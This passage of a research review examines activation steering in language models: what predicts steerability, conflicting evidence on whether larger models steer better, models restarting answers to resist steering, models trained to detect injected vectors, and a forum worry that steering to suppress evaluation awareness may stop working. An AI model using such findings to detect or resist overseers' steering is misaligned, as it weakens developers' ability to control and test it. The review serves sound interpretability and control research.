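Using the same steering vector for every input assumes that every input needs the same change. Braun tested steering on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For about a third of the questions, steering lowered the score of the desired answer relative to the other one. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets, and at 50% steering is as likely to push the model away from the desired answer as towards it.

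The steering vector is built from examples that each pair a question with a desired and an undesired answer. The difference between the two activations is the change needed for that question, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. If two differences are (3, 1) and (3, −1), their average is (3, 0), and both are close to it, with a cosine similarity of 0.95. If they are (1, 3) and (1, −3), their average is (1, 0), and both are far from it, with a cosine similarity of 0.32. Braun found that datasets whose differences agreed better with their average were easier to steer and had fewer inputs that moved the wrong way.

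Even in the most steerable datasets, the differences were far from perfectly aligned. A typical difference was about twice as long as the average vector in those datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If the differences within a dataset have similar lengths, their average cosine with the average vector is about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least steerable.

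The other useful predictor was how well the activations for desired and undesired answers were separated. Braun projected them onto the line between the two groups' averages and divided the gap between the averages by the spread within each group. Steering was more reliable when this ratio was higher.

Using more training examples or different ones did not solve the problem. For most datasets, the vector from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from all 500, although the 500 included the 150, which raises the figure. Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, with and without instructions, worked examples and the answer already filled in. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosines with one another of 0.07 to 0.86, but they all performed about equally well, and they still moved between 29% and 43% of inputs the wrong way. This is hard to reconcile with the idea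 that each behaviour has one true direction, although some of the vectors differ partly because they come from different token positions.

Bhattarai and Alhanai found a similar pattern in six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (V₊ + V₋)

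Here μ is the steering vector, and V₊ and V₋ are the total variances of the activations for desired and undesired answers. The ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76, so it accounts for a little over half of the variation. It predicted steerability about as well in the smaller models as in the larger ones.

To find out why, the researchers generated artificial activations in which they knew the target's true direction. Each activation combined the target with 20 to 120 other active features, and the full set had up to 100 times as many features as dimensions. The ratio correlated strongly with how well the difference in means matched the true direction (0.91) but not with the largest overlap between features (−0.01).

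This doesn't show that overlap is harmless, because the experiment had no language model in it and couldn't measure side effects. The correlation of 0.91 is also weaker evidence than it looks. The experiment varied the gap between the positive and negative examples, and a wider gap both raises the ratio and makes the true direction easier to find.

In the artificial data, more examples would fix a badly estimated direction because the other features average out. Braun's vectors barely changed after 150 pairs and still moved a third of the inputs the wrong way, so noise can't be the whole problem in real models. Either the averages contain something besides the concept, or no single direction describes the concept well.

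Billa found that in 30% to 90% of prompts where steering failed, depending on the task, the activation pointed against the steering vector. Billa takes this to mean that the model doesn't represent the concept for that prompt, which more pretraining might fix. Braun argues instead that adding a constant vector is too simple for many behaviours. That would call for a more flexible intervention, or for a model trained to keep each behaviour along one direction.

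Larger models might also separate the activations better, but neither study of these predictors shows whether they do. Braun used a single model, and Bhattarai and Alhanai compare how well the ratio predicts steerability at each model size, not how the ratio itself changes with size. They also caution that their evidence is correlational and comes only from multiple-choice questions. Training a model to separate the activations for a behaviour would therefore not necessarily make the behaviour easier to steer.

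## Does steering work better in larger models?

The most direct test of the argument for scale is to steer models of different sizes towards the same concepts and compare the results. At least five studies have made roughly this comparison. Steering worked better in larger models in two of them, worse in two, and showed no clear trend in the fifth. The researchers used different methods to choose the layer and strength and different measures of success, and such choices can produce a trend in either direction.

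### Results that favour larger models

The broadest comparison, by Daniel Beaglehole, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in February 2026. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, they steered some of the largest open models, such as Llama and DeepSeek, towards 512 concepts in five classes, including fears, moods and locations, and observed that "newer and larger" models were more steerable.

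Newer models tend to be larger, so it is hard to tell whether size itself improves steering. A newer model has usually also been trained on more text, and its developers have usually changed how they select that text and how they fine-tune the model. If steering works better in a recent model with 70 billion parameters than in an old one with 7 billion, size or any of these other differences could be the reason. Separating them would require comparing successive generations at one size, and several sizes within one generation.

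Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier version of the method in *Aggregate and conquer*. They use a nonlinear classifier to find a direction for each layer, add it at every layer and token, and let the strength differ by concept and model. This is fairer than giving every model the same strength, though the outcome then depends on how thoroughly they searched for a strength in each one. None of the other four studies covers nearly as many concepts, so the observation probably isn't a quirk of a few targets, but it is much weaker evidence about the cause.

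The Pythia models allow a better test of size alone, because EleutherAI trained every size on the same text in the same order. Billa tested 23 pairs of opposed answers on five of these models, adding the whole difference-in-means vector each time. Billa counted a concept as steerable if its linear accessibility, A_lin, exceeded 0.1 at some layer.

| Pythia model | Steerable concepts (of 23) | Average peak A_lin | Average gain in the target token's probability |
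|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 5 | 0.055 | 0.011 |
| 410M | 6 | 0.075 | 0.038 |
| 1B | 7 | 0.087 | 0.022 |
| 2.8B | 9 | 0.111 | 0.030 |
| 6.9B | 9 | 0.118 | 0.037 |

The number of steerable concepts rises with model size from 5 to 9 and levels off after 2.8 billion parameters. But this count can be obtained without steering the models. A_lin is much higher on prompts that a model answers correctly, and larger models presumably answer more prompts correctly, so the count could rise even if steering worked no better.

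The last column measures steering itself. Billa reports a 3.4-fold increase from the smallest model to the largest, but all of it comes between the smallest model and the 410M model. The gain is 0.038 in the 410M model and 0.037 in a model 17 times as large. On this evidence, the smallest Pythia is unusually hard to steer, and size makes little difference after that. The gains are small, at most 4 percentage points on average, and they measure only whether the concept appears.

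Billa's results for other model families favor scale more. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) had a higher peak A_lin than Gemma-2-2B in 12 of 15 comparisons across five task types. On geography, their peaks were between 0.54 and 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Gemma. Steering between Europe and Asia raised the target's probability by up to 0.20 in Gemma-2-2B and by 0.77 in Llama-3.1-8B. But these models come from four developers, so they differ in data and training recipe as well as size. In Pythia, where the data stayed the same across sizes, most of the advantage disappeared.

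### Results that favour smaller models

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) steered the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*. They tested one behaviour, refusing harmful requests. Each test question offered two answers. For example, one question asked for help stealing money, and the model could decline or offer tips. They computed a difference-in-means vector at every layer, added it at one layer at a time, and recorded how much the model's choice of answer changed.

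The largest effect came about 40% of the way through the network at every size, and it shrank as the models grew. Ali and colleagues summarise the decline with a curve:

y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

Here y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters, apparently in billions. The curve has three adjustable constants and was fitted to three models, so it can pass exactly through any three points that fall and level off. The good fit is therefore no evidence for this shape. The formula gives about 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B, so nearly all of the decline is between the two smaller models. If y is a change in the probability of an answer, the curve also can't apply to models as small as 1B, where it gives an impossible value of 1.66.

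Refusal complicates this comparison because developers train chat models to refuse. At all three sizes, steering away from refusal had a larger effect than steering towards it. Ali and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning has already pushed the models most of the way towards refusal, leaving little room for more. If fine-tuning also affected larger models more strongly, the same vector would move them less, and the trend would partly reflect fine-tuning. Ali and colleagues instead suggest that the vector has less effect in larger models because their extra layers drown it out.

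The steering strength may not have been comparable across models either. Ali and colleagues set the length of each vector to the average length of the differences between their paired examples, which doesn't make the push the same fraction of the residual stream in every model. They also found that the best layers for steering towards and away from refusal were two apart at 7B, one apart at 13B and identical at 70B, and took this as a hint that larger models could allow more precise control. Three models are too few to establish that, but it is compatible with their main result, since a weaker effect can also be more precise.

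Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, compared the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open model family. They wanted steered models to write examples of bad answers for training safety classifiers, so they chose four failings as concepts: unfaithfulness to a source text, toxicity, hallucination and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). For each concept, they fitted vectors by four methods from 128 pairs of examples, then generated answers to 100 prompts at ten strengths, adding the vector at every layer.

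A language model judged how strongly each answer showed the failing. The researchers measured coherence with a separate scoring model and vocabulary variety with a formula, then combined the three scores in a harmonic mean. The 7B model did significantly better in 8 of the 16 combinations of concept and method, the 32B model did better in 2, and the other 6 were inconclusive. The 7B model had the higher average in 14 of the 16. It also had the higher overall score on the concept alone, so the extra weight on variety doesn't explain the result.

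Steering strength again makes the comparison difficult. The researchers tested both models at the same ten strengths, without scaling them to the activations. They also compared the models over the whole range rather than each at its best strength, so a model that needed strengths outside the range would do worse. They added a vector at every layer, so a deeper model also received more of them. As the strength rose, answers mostly got shorter in the 7B model and longer in the 32B model, which suggests that the same strength had different effects on them.

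Deshpande and colleagues limit their conclusion to OLMo and call the earlier evidence on size contradictory. The toxicity results add little evidence, because raising the steering strength hardly made either model more toxic.

### How a fixed strength can create a trend

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested how much of a trend with model size can come from the way steering is measured. (This Wu did not lead the AxBench study.) They steered 17 open models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They first steered with the raw difference in means, using the same coefficient for every model and a fixed layer, and measured how much the probability of the target's first token rose. In five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, this effect grew steadily with size.

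The same coefficient added a vector up to 2.25 times as large in one model as in another, relative to the size of each model's activations. If d is the difference in means and h is the residual stream, a coefficient of 1 adds a vector of length ‖d‖ to one of length ‖h‖. The ratio ‖d‖/‖h‖ ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 across the five models, with no clear relation to model size.

Wu, Zhao and Chen asked Llama-3.1-8B for a short everyday story while steering it towards Paris. A push of 20% of the residual stream's length produced a fluent story with a view of the Eiffel Tower, but a push of 35% made the model keep repeating "Parisian". Raw coefficients aren't comparable even within one model. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, vectors from a linear probe needed about 20 times the coefficient of difference-in-means vectors to have a similar effect on Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2-2B.

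The correction is to set the strength as a fraction of the residual stream's length:

h' = h + c‖h‖d̂

Here d̂ is the unit vector d/‖d‖, so the added vector has length c‖h‖. Suppose h has length 100 and d has length 27 in one model, while in another they have lengths 400 and 48. With a raw coefficient of 1, the added vector is 27% as long as h in the first model and 12% as long in the second. With c = 0.2, the added vectors have lengths 20 and 80, which is 20% of h's length in both models.

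This formula still requires choosing a layer and a value of c. Wu, Zhao and Chen first picked both by hand, steering two-thirds of the way through each network with c = 1. They then took 24 concepts in 12 pairs, such as Paris and Tokyo, eagle and dolphin, or freedom and justice, and split them into four groups. They tested each group with whichever of 15 combinations of layer and c worked best on the other three. Choosing and testing on the same concepts would make a combination that happened to suit them look better than it is.

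They also replaced the first-token probability with a score that measures how much steering towards Paris raises the log-probability of words such as "Paris", "France" and "Eiffel" relative to the words for Tokyo. A concept passes if steering towards it raises this score, steering towards its partner lowers it, and random directions do neither. This guards against counting a vector that makes every city more likely.

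| Qwen3 model | Pass rate, layer and strength picked by hand | Pass rate, chosen on other concepts | Average effect, chosen on other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 | 9.4 |
| 1.7B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 17.2 |
| 4B | 0.25 | 0.79 | 6.9 |
| 8B | 0.50 | 0.79 | 13.2 |
| 14B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 13.1 |

Steering appears to get worse in larger models in the hand-picked column, but the simple recipe suggested that it gets better across the same five models. With the layer and strength chosen on other concepts, the pass rate is between 0.71 and 1.00 at every size. The two pass-rate columns aren't exactly comparable, because the hand-picked rates seem to come from an initial set of only 8 concepts.

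### What the corrected result shows

Wu, Zhao and Chen fitted a line to the steering effect against the logarithm of model size. The fitted effect rises by 0.31 for each doubling in size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73. There are about 4.5 doublings between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, so the total rise is about 1.4, compared with an average effect of about 12. At the top of the interval, the total rise would be 3.3, more than a quarter of the average. The result is therefore compatible with a slight decline, no change or a moderate improvement. Wu, Zhao and Chen describe it as no detectable trend rather than evidence that size doesn't matter.

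Even this interval is probably too narrow. It was calculated by repeatedly resampling the concepts, so it reflects how much the slope might change with different concepts but doesn't account for variation between models. Each model comes from its own training run, and the averages vary widely, from 17.2 at 1.7B to 6.9 at 4B. Treating each of the five averages as one observation gives almost the same slope, about +0.30, but with a 95% interval from about −3.7 to +4.3.

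When they repeated the analysis with three test prompts per concept instead of six, the interval ran from −2.87 to +4.05. They attribute the extra width to having fewer prompts. But halving the prompts should widen an interval by a factor of about 1.4 at most, and this one is eight times as wide as the six-prompt interval. Whatever the reason, the wide interval looks like a more realistic measure of what five models can show about size. They estimate that ruling out a rise of 0.3 per doubling would take three to four times as many concepts or models. Adding only concepts wouldn't be enough, because that can't average away the differences between training runs.

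The evidence for what caused the original trend is also weaker than the paper suggests. Wu, Zhao and Chen conclude that the raw units, the first-token score, and the fixed layer and strength together caused it, and that correcting any one of these removes it. They tested this by switching the units and the choice of operating point separately, and found no significant trend in any of the four combinations. But all four used the corrected score, so the experiment suggests that correcting the score was enough to remove the trend, and doesn't show that correcting only the units or only the operating point would have been. Correcting the units and operating point also didn't reduce the slope, which was +0.22 without those corrections and +0.31 with both.

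The audit doesn't refute the observation in *Science*. Wu, Zhao and Chen devised the simple recipe themselves, and they point out that researchers hadn't relied on such a recipe to claim that steerability emerges with size. Beaglehole and colleagues let the strength vary by model, so the problem with a fixed coefficient doesn't obviously apply to their work. It applies more directly to Deshpande and colleagues, who gave both models the same settings, and possibly to Ali and colleagues.

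The audit's corrected score covers only one of the four requirements for precise control, which is whether the concept appears. If the logarithms are natural, an average effect of 12 multiplies the odds of the Paris words against the Tokyo words by more than 100,000. The pushes in the grid ranged from 25% to 400% of the residual stream's length, while Llama-3.1-8B had already collapsed into repetition at 35% in the Paris example. As in Bas and Novak's experiments, the effect rose with strength and then fell, but the experimenters chose the layer and strength with the largest effect without checking whether the text was still readable. A larger model could have less side damage at the same effect, and this test would not detect it.

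Steering also worked best at 80% depth in every Qwen3 model. That was the deepest layer tested, so the best layer might be deeper still. The vectors came from only three to eight sentences per concept, many of which named the concept. For Paris, both the sentences and the scored words included "Paris" and "France", so part of the effect might come from the vector representing those words rather than the wider concept.

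### Differences between families

Wu, Zhao and Chen also steered five models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. Steering had a clearly positive effect on all of them, from +4.5 in Llama-3.1-70B to +22.9 in Gemma-2-27B. The trend with size differed between model families. The effect fell from 11.0 to 4.5 between the 8B and 70B Llama models, and from 29.4 to 17.8 between Microsoft's 3.8B and 14B Phi models. It rose from 21.0 to 22.9 between the 9B and 27B Gemma-2 models.

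These comparisons are rough because the researchers searched only two layers and three strengths for the five largest models, and ran them at lower numerical precision to save memory. The lower precision probably isn't the problem, since Qwen3-32B scored similarly in its two formats (+4.9 and +4.3). The smaller search might be, because it left out the weakest steering strengths. Wu, Zhao and Chen conclude only that steering still works at these sizes.

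The differences between families at a similar size are much larger than the trend across Qwen3 sizes. Among models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, the effect was 7.0 in Ministral, 11.0 in Llama, 13.2 in Qwen3 and 21.0 in Gemma. Differences in data, architecture and training could all contribute. The Qwen3 models were only pretrained, while the other three were also fine-tuned to follow instructions. The threefold gap between Ministral and Gemma hints that something other than size matters a great deal, but it is not yet evidence for any particular training method.

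The kind of concept matters about as much as model size. In Qwen3-8B, the average effect was 20.4 for objects, 17.4 for people, 14.6 for cities, 8.2 for animals and 7.5 for abstract ideas. Bhattarai and Alhanai cite earlier work which found that the dataset behind a steering vector often explains steerability better than the model does. Studies that use different concepts can therefore easily reach different conclusions about the effect of model size.

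Some of the gap between families could come from the calibration. Wu, Zhao and Chen warn that a push equal to the same fraction of the residual stream's length may not have the same effect in two models. Suppose that h has length 100 in both, and is the sum of a constant part, which is the same at every token, and a perpendicular part that varies with the text. The constant and varying parts might have lengths 98 and 20 in one model, and 60 and 80 in the other. If c is set to give a push of 20 in both, the push is as large as the varying part in the first model but only a quarter as large in the second.

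### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Models | Concepts | How the researchers set layer and strength | Trend with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaglehole and colleagues, in *Science* | Open models, including Llama and DeepSeek | 512 in five classes | In the earlier paper, every layer, with a strength for each concept and model | Better, but newer and larger models are not separated |
| Billa | Pythia, 160M to 6.9B | 23 pairs of opposed answers | Whole difference vector, not scaled to the residual stream | More steerable concepts up to 2.8B; little change in the measured effect after 410M |
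| Ali and colleagues | Llama 2 chat, 7B, 13B and 70B | Refusal | Every layer tried; strength from the length of the example differences | Worse, mostly between 7B and 13B |
| Deshpande and colleagues | OLMo-2, 7B and 32B | Four failings | Every layer; the same ten strengths for both models | Worse in 8 of 16 settings, better in 2 |
| Wu, Zhao and Chen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | 24 in five categories | Fraction of the residual stream's length; layer and strength chosen on other concepts | No detectable trend |

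Steering strengths were least comparable across model sizes in the studies that found a decline, and the study that found the clearest improvement did not separate model size from how new the models were. The better-controlled comparisons, Pythia without its smallest model and the corrected Qwen3 test, show little or no change, but they are too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. It seems that nobody has yet shown that size alone improves or worsens steering of a finished model.

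### How to separate size from data and recipe

Isolating the effect of parameter count requires models that differ only in size, trained on the same text in the same order, with either the same fine-tuning or none. The Pythia models come close. Billa has already steered them, but did not adjust the steering strength for each model and measured damage to unrelated text at only one of the five sizes. Repeating the experiment with calibrated strengths would take little compute. Its main weakness would be that most sizes have only one training run, so a lucky or unlucky run could be mistaken for an effect of size.

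Several runs per size would fix this, but the number needed could be large. The five Qwen3 averages have a standard deviation of about 4.5 around their fitted line. If separate runs of one size varied that much, detecting a rise of 0.31 per doubling in size would take about 60 runs at each of five sizes. With five runs at each size, researchers could detect a rise of about 1.1 per doubling, or a total rise from 0.6B to 14B of about 40% of the average effect. Runs that differ only in their random starting weights would probably vary less than the Qwen3 models do, so these estimates may be too pessimistic.

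Each model would need its own vectors, fitted to the same texts, for a mix of broad tones and narrow targets. The researchers should first check by prompting that every model can produce each concept, or they will mistake a model's inability to produce a concept for a failure of steering. They would then search layers and strengths in each model, starting well below c = 0.25, and choose the best combination using concepts that they leave out of the final test.

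Researchers could compare models at equal damage instead of at equal fractions of the residual stream. For each model, they would find the steering strength that changes next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by a fixed amount, then measure how much of the concept appears in readable answers. A model that shows more of the concept for the same damage is easier to steer precisely, whatever the value of c. Repeating this at several levels of damage would also show whether the effect is graded.

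The same protocol would test the rival explanations. Training models of one size on one, two and four times as much text would measure the effect of data, and changing only the training recipe would measure the effect of the recipe. Researchers could also widen some models and deepen others, since only width adds room for nearly perpendicular directions. The recipe or the architecture would be the more likely cause if, as size and data grew, steering added about the same amount of the concept at equal damage, while models of the same size from different developers still differed as much as Ministral and Gemma do.

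## Larger models that resist steering

A more capable model might counteract steering in ways that the comparisons across sizes could miss. It might recover partway through an answer, or keep giving a well-learned fact until the steering is strong enough to ruin the text. Ali and colleagues similarly suggested that the extra layers of larger models drown out the vector. Two experiments from 2026 test the idea more directly, one by steering models towards irrelevant topics and the other by steering them towards false answers.

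### Answers that restart partway through

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five chat models 38 everyday questions, such as how to add fractions or organise a closet, while steering them towards something unrelated. They steered by adding a direction from an SAE's dictionary at every generated token. They left out features that a question would normally activate, and also abstract features, because drift towards abstract features is hard to spot. For each remaining feature, they searched for the strength at which a model's first attempts at an answer scored about 30 out of 100, so models that were harder to steer were steered more strongly.

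The judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, counted a new attempt only where the text explicitly started over, with words such as "wait, that's not right". The researchers call it endogenous steering resistance (ESR) when the last attempt scores higher than the first. In one example, they steered Llama-3.3-70B towards human body positions while it explained probability. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The second still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics, so the steering was still affecting the answer.

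Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of nearly 4,900 steered answers, and 3.8% of all its answers met the definition of ESR. Llama-3.1-8B and the 2B, 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2 restarted in at most 1.2% of answers and had ESR rates below 1%. None of the 7,892 answers generated without steering included a restart. Four other judge models also ranked Llama-3.3-70B highest.

Llama-3.3-70B clearly shows more ESR than the other models, but the cause is uncertain. The Gemma models' rates stayed below 1% over a 13-fold increase in size. The two Llama models come from different releases, so they may differ in fine-tuning as well as size. The researchers also steered the 70B model at layer 33 of 80 and the 8B model at layer 19 of 32, so the larger model had 47 layers left to correct the disturbance and the smaller one had 13. They chose layer 33 partly because it gave clearer examples of ESR. McKenzie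 and colleagues say that, with five models from two families, they can't separate the effects of size, architecture and training. Hodgeson (2026) also calls the evidence for a link with size preliminary in *Endogenous Steering Resistance*, an essay for AE Studio, the company where most of the researchers work.

Even in the 70B model, more than 96% of steered answers showed no such recovery. The true recovery rate could be higher, because the judge didn't count answers that drifted back to the question without saying so. The researchers tried a second judge to catch these, but a person gave an average of 3.3 out of 10 to answers that this judge had scored 8 or more, so they didn't rely on it.

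### What triggers a restart

A model could restart because steering disturbed its activations or because it has already written off-topic words. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and had Llama-3.3-70B continue them without steering. It restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of the restarts improved the answer. With steering on throughout, it restarted on the same questions 2–3% of the time, and only about half of those restarts helped. Off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, and steering makes restarts rarer and less successful.

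It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic after a restart while steering continues. Using 447 cases of ESR, the researchers compared three kinds of steered text on a separate relevance score. Steered answers with no help averaged 8.7, steered continuations of a clean, on-topic opening averaged 30.4, and text that followed a restart averaged 54.5. So having relevant words nearby explains about half of the recovery. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the wording of the correction or some internal mechanism may explain the rest. Selection probably explains part of it too, because cases of ESR are by definition ones in which the later attempt went better, while the clean openings were not selected for how well their continuations turned out.

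The evidence for an internal mechanism comes from 26 SAE features that responded differently to matched and mismatched question-answer pairs. Setting them to zero lowered the ESR rate from 3.8% to 2.8% (roughly 185 answers to 137), while setting 26 similarly active random features to zero gave a rate of 4.2%. The 26 features therefore seem to contribute, but they don't look like a dedicated detector of off-topic text, since about half were at least as active on matched pairs. A check on 20 new questions found about 12 cases of ESR before the change and 9 after it, which is too few to add much evidence.

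Prompting and training can both make a model restart more often. Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track raised the 70B model's restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7% and its ESR rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. The smaller models gained less. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples of a model going off topic, saying so and starting again, training it only on the correction. With more of these examples, the model restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. Training can therefore produce restarts, including some successful corrections, without a larger model. The researchers tried only one training recipe and never trained with steering switched on.

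### Detecting a push and resisting it

A model might also resist steering better if it could detect the injected vector. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers add a concept vector to the residual stream and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. They compared checkpoints of one 32-billion-parameter OLMo model from each stage of its training, so size can't explain the differences. The pretrained model and the version fine-tuned on example answers couldn't tell whether a vector had been injected. After preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two answers, false alarms fell to about zero and the model detected some real injections. Preference training also produced this ability in the researchers' own training runs, but further training on the preferred answers alone did not.

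The evidence on size is mixed. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation and then asked the models about them. When the prompt included a document on how a model could detect the injection, accuracy (50% is chance) was 69.6% for a 32B Qwen model and 88.6% for a 72B one. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

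Models that can detect steering don't necessarily resist it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned models to report injected concepts, then steered them towards wrong answers to 150 factual questions. They added the steering vector at the last token of the prompt and measured how often the models gave the targeted wrong answer, averaged over six steering strengths.

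| Model | Targeted wrong answers before detection training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 42.6% |

Every model became easier to steer after training. Under strong steering, the original models often produced garbled text, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the false answer. The training probably made the models easier to steer partly by damaging them. Gemma 2 9B, which changed most, also fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on a general knowledge benchmark and from 82.8% to 13.0% on school mathematics.

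### The viable steering window

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, is also about steering models towards false answers. Its motivation is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Developers may want to suppress this by steering, in effect making the model treat a test as real use. The post uses a false factual answer as a stand-in for that.

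The experimenter had Claude do the work, using models from Google's Gemma 3 family. The steering vector was the difference between the activations at "owl" and at "hawk" in a sentence saying what kind of bird a caracara is. The models were then asked what kind of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon) at a range of steering strengths. One curve shows the share of answers containing "owl", and the other shows the drop in score on five simple Python questions under the same steering. The viable steering window is the range of strengths at which the model gives the false answer but its coding is still mostly intact.

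The window was smaller in larger models. The largest had no window, because they became incoherent before they started to answer "owl". The experimenter repeated the test on the three smaller models with a geography question, steering towards Sydney instead of Canberra, and a planet question, steering towards Venus instead of Mercury. The window again shrank as the models got larger, though the planet question was easier to steer than the others.

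Poorly calibrated strength can't easily explain a missing window. The window runs from s_F, the strength at which half the answers are false, to s_D, the strength at which the coding score has halved. Doubling the length of the steering vector halves both, so it doesn't change which comes first. It does halve the window's width, s_D − s_F, so the ratio s_D/s_F would be a fairer comparison between models. A sweep can also step over a narrow window or use a layer where steering works badly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models respond to steering at fewer layers after fine-tuning on example answers.

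The range of steering strengths tested also matters. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), steering had no effect on the rate of incorrect answers in two of seven runs until the researchers scaled the strength to each model's activations. The effects that then appeared were hard to tell from noise because there were only 60 answers per setting.

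Locating the edges of a window takes far more than five coding questions. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, defines the usable range with three large benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. For each strength α, Raj estimates the change in accuracy on every benchmark and takes the pessimistic end of its 95% confidence interval, L_k. The strength is allowed if the worst of these stays within a budget ε:

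min(L₁, L₂, L₃) ≥ −ε

If a strength's pessimistic changes on the three benchmarks are −0.8, −2.1 and −0.5 percentage points, it fails a budget of 1 point and passes a budget of 3. Among the allowed strengths, Raj picks the one that changes the target behaviour most, then tests it on new questions. At a budget of 1 point, 37.5% of the chosen interventions both changed the behaviour and stayed within budget on the new questions, even though Raj chose them using over 1,400 questions per benchmark. At 3 points, 72.7% did. Some interventions that passed still damaged abilities outside the three benchmarks. All four of Raj's models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the study doesn't test whether the window shrinks as models get larger.

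The forum experiment's steering vector was also crude because it came from a single pair of words. Bas and Novak found that, for a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples could be applied more strongly before the answers collapsed. A better vector might have widened the window at every model size, but that wouldn't explain why the window shrank as the models grew.

### Why a known fact is a hard target

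The simplest explanation for the shrinking window is that larger models have learned the facts better. Suppose "falcon" leads "owl" by 2 in a small model's final scores and by 6 in a large model's. If those are the only two candidates, the models give "falcon" probabilities of 88% and 99.8%. Suppose also that each unit of steering strength closes the gap by 1 in both models, and that coding breaks down at a strength of 4. The small model gives the false answer, "owl", at strengths above 2, so its window runs from 2 to 4. The large model would need a strength above 6, so it has no window, even though it hasn't detected or corrected the steering.

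Steering towards a topic or a style rarely has to overcome a lead like this. A story has many places where an owl could appear, and almost any answer can be a little warmer. Larger models could therefore be harder to push into a particular falsehood but no harder to steer towards a tone. That would fit the flat trend Wu, Zhao and Chen found when they steered Qwen3 models towards ordinary concepts. In the replies, the experimenter similarly suspects that larger models recall facts through circuits spread over more layers, which a single vector can't easily override. The original post also says that a vague inference, such as whether a conversation is a test, may be easier to change than a clear fact. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* finds that steering can make models mention being tested more often, though the amount varies by model.

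Fonseca Rivera and Africa's figures don't show the same clear decline with size. Before detection training, steering produced the targeted falsehood in 24.2% of answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 21.2% from the 32B version. That difference is small compared with the variation among models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which ranged from 14.1% to 33.0%. But the figures are averages over steering strengths, including some that made the text incoherent, so they could hide a narrower range of strengths at which steering works in the larger model. At the highest strength, 55% of the 32B model's answers were incoherent.

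A fairer test would use facts that all the models give with about the same confidence. If the window still shrank with size, better knowledge of the facts couldn't be the whole reason. If it didn't, the forum result would mostly reflect what larger models have learned, and a model might learn the same things from more pretraining text without being larger.

### Replies to the forum post

Two replies offer possible explanations for the resistance, but no way to test them. One suggests that Google might have done something to its open models that blocks simple steering. The experimenter thinks this is unlikely, since Gemma exists partly for this kind of research, but allows that ordinary safety training could have the same effect by accident. The other reply attributes the resistance to self-repair, the tendency of later layers to compensate for a disturbance in earlier ones.

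Other replies focused more on the method. One commenter who looked at the code recommended steering at more layers and using more varied questions. They also reported no clear limit with size when they used a different method, which edits the model's weights, on Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. This is a developer's own account of a competing method, but it is some evidence that, among the smaller Gemma 3 models, resistance doesn't increase with size for every kind of intervention.

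Another commenter argued that adding one vector is the crudest form of steering, and that the post gives no reason why methods couldn't improve as models do. The experimenter agreed that better methods need testing, and described the post as pointing out signs of a problem rather than solving it. The experimenter still worried that control would then depend on people continually finding better steering methods as models grow.

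## Better ways to fit a steering vector to an existing model

The forum discussion left open whether a better steering method would have changed the result. Researchers can test this by fitting vectors to the same model with different methods. The method makes a large difference on AxBench. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the difference in means scores 0.322 out of 2, a vector from a 2026 method scores 0.905, and prompting scores 1.075.

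### Training a vector on example answers

ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation fine-tuning) was AxBench's best method for learning a single direction. It adjusts the vector to raise the steered model's probability of example answers that contain the concept, using the ordinary next-token loss:

loss = −Σᵢ log p_v(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

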